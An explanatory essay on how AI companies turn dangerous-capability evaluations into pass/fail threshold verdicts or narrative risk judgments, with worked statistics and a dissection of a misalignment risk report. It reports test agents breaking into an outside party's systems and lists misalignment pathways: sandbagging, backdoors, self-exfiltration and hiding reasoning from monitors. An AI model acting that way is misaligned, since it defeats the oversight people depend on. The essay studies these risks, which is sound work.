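# Pass/fail thresholds and expert judgment in reports on dangerous AI capabilities

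## Dangerous capability evaluations and the reports that publish them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The companies that build the most capable models run these evaluations before release, and often during training and after release. The evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

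Companies publish the results with a conclusion in one of two styles. A threshold verdict is a statement of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the company calls for stronger safeguards. A narrative judgment is a conclusion about risk that experts reach by weighing mixed evidence in prose, with no single deciding test. The style matters because many people who rely on these reports never see the underlying evidence.

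### From a threat to a decision

Suppose a company has trained a new model, M, and wants to know whether M is safe to release. The testers begin with a threat scenario in which a person with a science degree, some money and no laboratory experience asks M for help in making a known pathogen.

The most direct test would be to give determined non-experts basic equipment and the model and have them try to produce and release a real weapon, while a control group tries without the model. Holden Karnofsky imagined this experiment in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. Nobody can run it, so testers use substitutes. They can have novices do comparable laboratory work with a harmless stand-in, or put a human expert in the model's place and watch where people get stuck. They can also ask the model questions about biology, which is far cheaper and was the most common approach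 when Karnofsky wrote.

A low score on an easy test is informative, because a model that cannot answer the questions could hardly coach someone through the work, but a high score is much less informative. Karnofsky (2024) warned in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that once models improved, easy tests would no longer provide reassurance or a clear sign of danger.

The testers also have to get M to show its full ability, which they call elicitation. M will score too low if they prompt it badly, give it too few tools, or overlook that its training makes it refuse some questions. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on know-how behind biological weapons. Astra answered 63% correctly. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, a deliberately cautious method, the figure rose to 90%.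 The expert mark was 80%, so whether Astra scored above or below it depended entirely on how OpenAI counted refusals.

Once M has its results, somebody has to interpret them, and somebody more senior has to decide what to do. The company can add safeguards, limit who gets the model, hold it back, or pause training of its successors. OpenAI did all of these to some degree with Astra in summer 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its policy. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

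By 18 August, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It attributed the slowdown to the Astra results and to a separate incident in which agents running one of its cyber tests had broken into an outside party's systems. Further testing led OpenAI to declare, in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, at first opening the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

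### Kinds of test

The virology test that OpenAI gave Astra is a typical question set. It has 322 items from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk. Each item describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of those experts, as its trigger score. It treats a result at that level as a sign that a threshold is near or crossed. Astra scored 55.78% before any adjustment for refusals.

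In an agent task, testers give the model tools and a goal, then leave it to work. ExploitBench, for instance, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A grader checks how far the model gets with each, from reaching the faulty code to running its own commands. Astra got full marks, but OpenAI distrusted the result because the flaws could have been in Astra's training data. On one item, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on those too, and in the process it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

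Unlike the other two kinds of test, a human uplift trial has people attempt tasks with the model's help. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models, with the safety filters off, alongside the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group finished the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

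The trial detected no difference between the groups, though with so few finishers it could easily have missed a modest one. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The researchers later added a pooled analysis, which estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because that interval includes 1, the result is consistent with no benefit.

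On computer-based tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recounted that well before the laboratory trial began, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The question scores alone would have led readers to expect a far larger effect in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues observed. However, their trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about a model like Astra. Uplift trials take months, and developers release newer models in the meantime.

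Expert red-teaming is the least standardized of the four. Specialists work with the model directly, push it towards dangerous results and judge what they see. In one such test, OpenAI had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. Astra combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands on the host machine as soon as the browser opened a particular file. In biology, testers cannot let the attack run to the end, so the assessment depends more on the specialists' opinion. In an outside review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that most of the company's case on novel biological and chemical weapons depended on red-teaming by experts and non-experts.

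### The documents and their readers

Companies publish their thresholds and their test results in separate documents. The thresholds are in a safety framework, which is a company's policy on which capabilities it watches for and what it will do when they appear. Examples are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The test results are in the system card, a report published with a model that also gives the company's conclusions. System cards cover much besides dangerous capabilities. Astra's, for example, has sections on jailbreaks and on users under 18.

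A risk report is a periodic document that argues for an overall level of risk across a company's models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, requires the company to publish one every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything. The report must cover publicly available models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, which a test score cannot show. In its report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

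Readers want different things from these reports. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report and make the final decision on any release that depends on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, then receive the report along with staff criticisms of it. At least 200 employees see the full text. The public gets a redacted version and often cannot tell how much the redactions matter.

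External review is meant to narrow that gap. An outside body sees more than the public version of a report and publishes its assessment. For example, Anthropic supplied unpublished material for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

Regulators and rival companies also read these reports. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. Anthropic has made some of its promises conditional on being confident that competitors are taking similar precautions, and competitors' reports could help provide that confidence.

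### If-then commitments

Most of these policies link test results to actions through if-then commitments. In the form that Karnofsky set out for the Carnegie Endowment, the developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready.

Karnofsky's worked example concerns a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. If a model could advise that person well enough to give them a substantial chance (say, above 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, its developer must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it and that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its weights, the files needed to run a copy. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it. Because tests are imprecise,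 Karnofsky suggested that the promise take effect when a model nears the capability, before it clearly has it.

Karnofsky wanted the commitments to try out, and build agreement around, a framework that governments might later turn into regulation. He also wanted them to help developers plan which safeguards they would need, and by when. Part of the appeal was political, because people who expected dangerous models soon could sign the same promise as people who thought they would never arrive. The second group would have to do little more than pay for testing. Karnofsky conceded that testing would probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability, and that voluntary promises alone would not stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities.

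METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, with Karnofsky's help, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed, and Google DeepMind published *The Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen companies agreed to write their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies, of which nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development.

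Anthropic has since loosened the link between crossing a threshold and having to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, and now argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still publishes thresholds, but the full safeguards for them are recommendations to the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Two companies can therefore both report that a model "has crossed the threshold" when only one of them has committed to delaying its model.

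### Two conclusions about one model

Back to M. Suppose it beats most virologists on the question set. Novices who use it in a laboratory do slightly better than those who do not, but few of them finish. The expert red-teamers find it useful for planning and wrong about several difficult steps. The company could end its report like this:

> M has not crossed our capability threshold for helping novices produce known biological weapons. Release does not require the safeguards we tie to that threshold.

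Or, from the same evidence, like this:

> We judge that the risk of M helping a novice cause a biological catastrophe is low, though higher than for our previous model. M answers laboratory questions better than most virologists. Novices who used it rarely finished the work, and our experts found errors that a beginner would probably miss. We are less sure of this judgment than we were last time, because the trial used an earlier version of M.

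A board member who reads the first conclusion knows what happens next, and an outsider can check it against the company's published policy. Neither can tell how far M fell short of the threshold, or that the question set and the laboratory results pointed in opposite directions. The second conclusion includes this information but leaves out what the company would have done if the risk had been "moderate" and where "low" ends. Another group of experts might have chosen "moderate" based on the same results.

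Reports often pair a pass/fail verdict with expert judgment, which can include warnings that the verdict leaves out. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It added that the call was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

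A report can fail its readers in four ways, whether it uses pass/fail thresholds or expert judgment. Its conclusion is ambiguous if two careful readers can interpret it differently. It is open to gaming if a company can meet the letter of a test or reporting rule without the safety that the rule was meant to show. It gives false reassurance if it leaves readers more confident of safety than the evidence warrants. It is not useful for decisions if the people who must approve, restrict or stop a model cannot tell from it what to do.

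## How a test score becomes a threshold verdict

A company has to complete six steps to reach the verdict that M "has not crossed our capability threshold." It describes a dangerous ability in words, chooses something measurable to stand in for that ability, and sets a trigger score. It leaves a safety margin for progress between tests. Then it makes a finding and links the finding to a safeguard. A mistake at any one of these steps can make the verdict wrong or useless.

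### From a described danger to a required safeguard

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) is a good example to examine in detail because it gave a number or a named task for almost every step. One danger it covered was a model that could copy itself, gather resources and keep running without human help.

Anthropic put the threshold at "early signs" of that ability. Wording like this leaves room for argument, and more detail only partly helps. In its May 2025 version, Anthropic described the would-be weapon maker as someone with a basic technical background, funding and up to a year to spend, but the threshold still depended on whether a model could "significantly" help that person. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was unsure where to draw the line. It kept a list of the specific abilities that would count, but treated it as too sensitive to publish.

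As a stand-in for self-copying, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take an expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service that collected customers' access keys, and another was to add a simple feature to Flask, a common tool for building websites. A model could do all five and still not last long on the internet once people tried to shut it down. It could also fail for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as giving up early, so Anthropic wanted a person to read the transcripts and explain each failure. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it supplements its automated tests with expert-led "deep dives" to make sure the tests measure the right things.

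Anthropic set the trigger at half of the five tasks. A task counted as passed if the model solved it at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that people could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. This rule was cautious, since a model with exactly a 10% chance on each try would pass a given task 65% of the time and would pass at least three tasks, enough to reach the trigger, about 77% of the time. Anthropic picked 50% because it seemed conservative, but offered no evidence that the danger begins anywhere near that score.

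The safety margin is there because a model may become dangerous between tests without anyone noticing. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that developers would have needed to train an equally capable model without better methods. It would test after every fourfold increase, and it aimed to have the tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

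Suppose a model just misses the trigger. By the next test it has four times the effective compute, which is two-thirds of the dangerous level, so the test still catches it in time. If the true margin were threefold instead of sixfold, the model would be a third past the dangerous level before anyone tested it again. Google DeepMind promised an "adequate safety buffer" for the same reason in the first version of its framework.

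Next, people have to decide what the score means. Under the 2023 policy, if a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and consider whether the test had been "overly conservative". If so, staff could write new tests, and training could resume after the board approved the change. This is a reasonable way to correct a bad test, but it could also make it easy to discard a test because its result was inconvenient. Google DeepMind (2025) also did not treat an alert as decisive, and described a wider assessment that ends in an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

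The threshold exists to trigger safeguards. For a model that crossed it, Anthropic promised security that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to defeat, and expert red-teaming before release. If a model had already crossed the threshold during training, Anthropic would lock down its weights, and executives would decide whether to delete them.

Other companies have been less definite about what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind (2024) promised a "mitigation plan" that would weigh overall benefits and risks, but did not specify what action it would take. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at its "High" level, and during development as well for one at "Critical", according to The Decoder's report *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

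### Limits on ability and limits on risk

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from industries that have used risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

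The same capability threshold can correspond to very different levels of risk. In Karnofsky's example, a model gives a malicious person with no expertise a 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If society would accept a one-in-10,000 chance of such an attack each year, the model without safeguards stays within that limit only if such a person tries at most about once in a thousand years. If someone tries every ten years, the risk is one in 100 per year, a hundred times the limit. The difference comes from how many people want to misuse the model, which no test of the model can measure.

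Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm and work out which abilities would push the risk over that limit. Those abilities would become the capability thresholds, and the company would rely mainly on them in deciding whether to go ahead.

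Capability thresholds are used because testers can measure abilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. That chance is hard to estimate because there have been few incidents to learn from, and because the necessary information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about possible attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore wanted risk thresholds to inform the choice of capability thresholds without dictating it, at least until the estimates improve.

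They also saw that fixing a limit in advance gives a company a reason to produce a low risk estimate, even though it prevents the company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. There is also no obvious number to borrow from other fields. The acceptable yearly risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, did suggest figures for AI. If a company set one safety level at a yearly risk of one in 10,000, it would set the level below at one in a million, both before counting the effect of safeguards.

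### What a pass or a fail can show

Some tests, like the easy question sets in biology, can only rule an ability out. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic used a wide range of software tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours as a checkpoint on the way to automated AI research. If a model failed, Anthropic would conclude that it couldn't automate AI research, but a pass would only lead Anthropic to start testing for that ability directly.

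Tests that closely copy the dangerous work are better at showing that an ability exists than that it doesn't. If novices using a model complete laboratory steps that novices without one cannot, the model has helped them. If they do no better, the result is harder to interpret, as it was for Hong and colleagues.

To reach a verdict of "not crossed", a company must show that the model is clearly below the threshold. This is hard because a model may fail a test only because the testers did not draw out its full ability. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, but ruling out an ability requires an upper bound.

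In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), argued that company reports tend to blur this difference. They explore what a model can do, but readers need to know whether the testers kept making the tasks harder until the model began to fail. Making tasks hard enough is increasingly difficult. By early 2025, models did about as well on METR's eight-hour AI research tasks as experts from leading labs did in their first two hours. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that such judgments had become more subjective than it would like.

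### Luck in a 40-task test

Even a well-chosen test gives a slightly different score each time. Suppose a company gives its model 40 tasks and adds safeguards if the model solves 20 or more. The company thinks a model becomes dangerous when its true success rate, the share of such tasks it would solve in the long run, reaches 50%.

A model with a true rate of 45% should not trigger the safeguards. If it has the same chance on every task, and success on one does not affect another, the chance that it solves at least 20 is

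P(X ≥ 20) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.45^k × 0.55^(40−k), for k from 20 to 40,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 40. This comes to 0.316, so the model triggers the safeguards by luck about 32% of the time. A model with a true rate of 55% should trigger them. The matching sum for 19 or fewer successes is 0.213, so that model escapes about 21% of the time. The two errors differ because a score of exactly 20, which either model gets about 10% of the time, counts as a trigger.

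The company can change the balance by moving the trigger:

| Tasks needed to trigger safeguards | 45% model triggers them | 55% model escapes them |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 13% | 43% |
| 20 | 32% | 21% |
| 18 | 56% | 8% |
| 16 | 79% | 2% |

With a trigger of 16, the company almost never misses the more capable model, but it usually adds safeguards to the weaker one too. If the company expects to meet both kinds of model equally often, lowering the trigger from 20 to 16 is worthwhile when a miss is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss probably is that much worse for catastrophic risks, although false alarms also make people less willing to act on the next alarm.

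More tasks would reduce both error rates, to roughly 12% and 9% with 160 tasks and a trigger of 80. But good tasks take a long time to write and are expensive to run. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed up to about $1,000 per attempt and ten attempts per task, so 160 tasks could cost up to about $1.6 million. More tasks also don't fix poor elicitation. If the testers prompt the 55% model so badly that it performs like the 45% one, a bigger test will make them more confident in the wrong answer.

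### What Anthropic changed after a year

When Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, it disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the old one. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It had replaced the sample self-copying tasks with others without updating the policy, though one reading of the policy required an update. Some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

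The three days hardly matter, but the missing elicitation and the missing margin are more serious because a "not crossed" verdict depends on both. Testing at every fourfold increase is safe only if the margin is larger than fourfold, and for that domain Anthropic had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". However, Anthropic could report these shortfalls so precisely because it had written down precise requirements. If it had promised only to test "with an appropriate margin", it would have been much harder to show that it had broken the promise.

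Anthropic concluded instead that it needed more flexibility. It stopped specifying tests in advance and gave several reasons in the policy's changelog. Tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers, or trigger long before a model was dangerous. Its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve each one was impractical. Testing every three months had pushed teams to run tests when they should have been improving them, so Anthropic changed the interval to six months.

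Anthropic also dropped the fixed elicitation budget. Under the 2023 policy, an ability counted as present if Anthropic could bring it out with extra work costing less than 1% of the model's training cost. Under the new policy, testers were to match the effort of a realistic attacker. Anthropic removed the sixfold margin as well, because it thought the science was not mature enough to support a precise figure.

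Its best evidence for these changes is the self-copying threshold. Anthropic decided that models at that level would not need the stronger safeguards after all, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing. The company had come to think that the most precise trigger in its 2023 policy was set at the wrong level of ability.

Under the new policy, staff had to make a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The case had to cover the likely routes to harm, the test results, the elicitation, and a forecast of how much the model might improve before the next round. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the case was good enough. If staff could not make the case, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

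One reader of Anthropic's announcement on an online forum objected that the "if" in the company's if-then commitments now depended on the personal judgment of two executives, one of whom had every incentive to release the model. Another reader answered that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that under the new one the executives could only reject a case for safety made by staff, not declare a model safe on their own. The first reader withdrew part of the objection but maintained that the old condition, "at least 50% of the tasks", was more objective than anything in the new text.

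That is true of self-copying, but Anthropic had never published a trigger score for biological weapons, so there was less objectivity to lose than the critic first suggested. The power to reject a case also offers limited protection when its writers work for the reviewer.

### The case for verdicts

Supporters of threshold verdicts can point out that a company chooses its threshold before money is at stake. Once a model is finished, the company has strong reasons to decide that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues thought that limits set in advance could prevent this motivated reasoning.

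A company can still rewrite a promise it made in advance, though having made it makes changing course more embarrassing. Anthropic's 2025 policy already allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections, and OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Painter had thought it very likely that developers would feel pressure to break their own red lines once others did, but still saw some value in drawing them, because a company that openly abandons a published limit gives governments a clear reason to step in and a description of the rule it wished everyone would follow.

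Anyone can compare a published score with a published trigger, and this is also supposed to make verdicts easier for outsiders to check. But outsiders can rarely check whether the tasks represent the danger or how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and these matter more than the comparison. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that Google DeepMind's 2026 framework still depends on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. Painter worried that companies would publish detailed results that no technically qualified outsider would go through. The lack of outside checking is probably the most damaging objection to verdicts, because a precise score can make the unchecked choices behind it look more solid than they are. External review could answer much of this objection if the reviewers see the tests as well as the scores.

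The idea that thresholds give safeguard work a deadline has better support. Painter, whose organization advises companies on these policies, reported that the policies lead companies to hire people and spend money on security sooner than they otherwise would have. Executives may regard safety work as worthwhile but unrelated to the product until a threshold means that unfinished safeguards could delay the next model. Anthropic still counts this pressure among the successes of its earlier policies. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that the Astra results and that summer's security incident had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containment. This evidence is consistent, though all of it comes from companies or their advisers.

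A deadline can have bad effects too. It gives a company that is running late a reason to question the test. It may also be unrealistic for small developers. Painter described one that might have to move its entire team of 30 onto security to meet the proposed standard. A company can also set deadlines without thresholds. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, hoping to create the same pressure.

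Finally, verdicts might let readers compare companies, but only if the companies use much the same tests, triggers and baselines. By early 2025, Painter regarded the policies as a "pseudo-standard" for comparing the safety plans of very different companies, but verdicts are much harder to compare than plans. In the 40-task example, a company with a trigger of 16 would have a 79% chance of reporting that the 45% model had crossed the line, and a company with a trigger of 22 would have a 13% chance. Companies can also measure a model's help against different baselines. Anthropic's 2025 policy compared it with what people could find online in 2023, and a company that used a later date, when other AI models were already giving similar help, would find a smaller effect. Somebody other than the companies would probably have to set common tests, triggers and baselines.

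## How a narrative report argues for a level of risk

A company that does not let a trigger score decide the level of risk has to persuade its readers by describing what could go wrong and giving evidence on each point. It then rates the risk, for example as "low". GovAI wrote in March 2026 that Anthropic explained its decisions to proceed in a more structured way than any other leading AI company. Anthropic's reports on whether its models might commit sabotage are also the easiest to assess, because METR has reviewed several of them.

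### What counts as a narrative judgment

A narrative judgment has to state a conclusion about risk and explain how the mixed evidence supports it. The imaginary model M beat most virologists on a question set but gave novices little help in the laboratory. A table of those results is not a narrative judgment, because readers have to work out for themselves how risky M is. The statement "Our biologists think M is low-risk" contains a conclusion but no reasoning, so a reader who doubts it can examine only the biologists' credentials.

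A narrative judgment can resemble a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The writer of a safety case breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, and the writer of a narrative report can do the same. But a safety case has to show that the system meets a standard, and if it fails to, the developer should not go ahead. The writer of a narrative judgment estimates how large the risk is and may conclude that it is high. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Anthropic can then argue that the benefits justify going ahead.

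Both kinds of document draw on the same few arguments. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by the blogger miclchen, distinguishes arguments that a model could not cause the harm (inability) from arguments that safeguards would stop it if it tried (control). Anthropic adds a third argument, that the model has no inclination to try.

### The August 2026 argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. One of the report's three threat scenarios is misalignment in high-stakes settings. In this scenario, a model with broad access inside an organization uses that access, on its own initiative, to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. The analysis focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic is keeping for internal use.

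In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi goes through the definition of misalignment. Something a model computes is misaligned if it can affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. Honest mistakes do not count.

Anthropic lists eight pathways to harm. A model could hold back effort on safety research (sandbagging) or undermine particular safety projects. It could plant backdoors in code or poison training data to help future misaligned models. It could copy itself to computers outside the company, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also sabotage research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

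Eight numbered claims, shortened here, then support the rating:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight that Anthropic relies on.
2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
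5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic's analysis of the threats is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately is low.

Pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so Anthropic would expect to see it during training or testing. Testers could plausibly miss context-dependent misalignment because it appears only under narrow conditions.

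The first six claims concern misalignment that arises by accident and leads to harm along one of the eight pathways. Anthropic calls this the covered risk and treats it as a sum of three parts: known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent misalignment. Each part is a product:

chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

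The claims rate these quantities in words, but invented numbers make it easier to see how they combine. Measure harm as the chance of a catastrophe if nothing intervened:

| Misalignment | Chance it exists | Chance of catastrophe if unchecked | Share safeguards miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Certain | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
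| Unknown, context-dependent | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |

The total is 3 in 10,000. If Claim 1 is wrong and the models are good at hiding what they do, safeguards might miss half the harm from known and context-dependent misalignment instead of a tenth, which would raise each of those results to 5 in 10,000. Clean test results would also be less reassuring, so the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment might rise to 1 in 100, and its result to 10 in 10,000. A mistake in this one claim could therefore raise the total to 20 in 10,000, nearly seven times the original figure.

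Claim 1 therefore matters most. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail without it. The evidence for it is that the models do badly on tests of whether they can reason without writing the reasoning down, keep things out of their written reasoning, and disguise their actions. However, a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize such a test and do badly on purpose. Anthropic lists the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes as a limitation of its analysis, but thezvi still thought that Claim 1 was probably true for now.

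The argument for Claim 3 has a related weakness. Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt that its models have unknown pervasive misalignment. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment, a set of tests and observations of how the models behave, each make such misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behavior and its review of the training these models actually received each make it "somewhat unlikely". From these four reasons, Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely". That conclusion is reasonable if the reasons are independent, since four independent reasons that each halve the odds would cut them to a sixteenth. But if one blind spot could mislead Anthropic on all four, together they might do little more than halve the odds.

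Claim 5 rests partly on the argument that a model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic would need to notice only one of them. If monitoring had an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt, a model that made 100 attempts would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of never being caught. This argument does not apply to harm that a single success makes permanent, and Anthropic argues separately about irreversible threats. thezvi doubted the argument even for reversible threats, because the dangerous attempts might look much like the minor misbehavior that Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

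Anthropic concluded from these claims that the covered risk was very low, but rated it "low" because the company had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for raising the rating from "very low". thezvi pointed out that Claim 8 would have led to the same rating anyway. The overall risk includes deliberately engineered misalignment, which Anthropic rates as "low", so the overall rating cannot be lower than that.

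### What "low" means

The definitions thezvi discusses cover misalignment carefully but attach no probability to "low" or "very low". A one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance could both count as "very low". In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic explained that "very low" meant its models posed no "significant risk" of acting on their own in ways that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe, which leaves readers to guess what "significant" means.

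Even the reviewers used the risk ratings inconsistently. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was "low" in its summary and "very low" in its main assessment. Less than a year later, the most prominent change in Anthropic's report was a move from one of those ratings to the other.

A report's comparisons and warnings are more informative than labels such as "very low". For example, in an April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

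### How the argument changed in a year

Anthropic first tried this kind of report in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, examined nine risk pathways and made three general claims. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same between conversations.

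Anthropic wrote the previous report for practice, but it wrote the next one, on Claude Opus 4.6, to comply with its policy. GovAI explains that under the policy then in force, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the rewritten policy, still treats sabotage as its first threat. Its opening claim is about what Anthropic expected before testing, based on earlier models and training incentives, and its next claim is about the alignment assessment. By August, Anthropic had made covert capabilities Claim 1 and dropped one of the nine pathways, the one in which a model harms its developer by leaking information.

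The pilot's claim about unreliability soon became less convincing. miclchen gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours, meaning it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. Anthropic now relies less on models being unable to do complex work and more on them being unable to do it secretly. It called the risk "very low" in the pilot and again for Mythos Preview six months later, although one of the pilot's three main supports had become much weaker. The other evidence may have been strong enough to justify the same rating, but a reader who followed only the ratings would not have known that the argument had changed.

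### What METR accepted and disputed

For its October 2025 review, METR read an unredacted version of the pilot report, asked Anthropic further questions and interviewed one of its employees. METR agreed with the report's overall conclusion, its assessment of all nine pathways and its claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks. It "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals.

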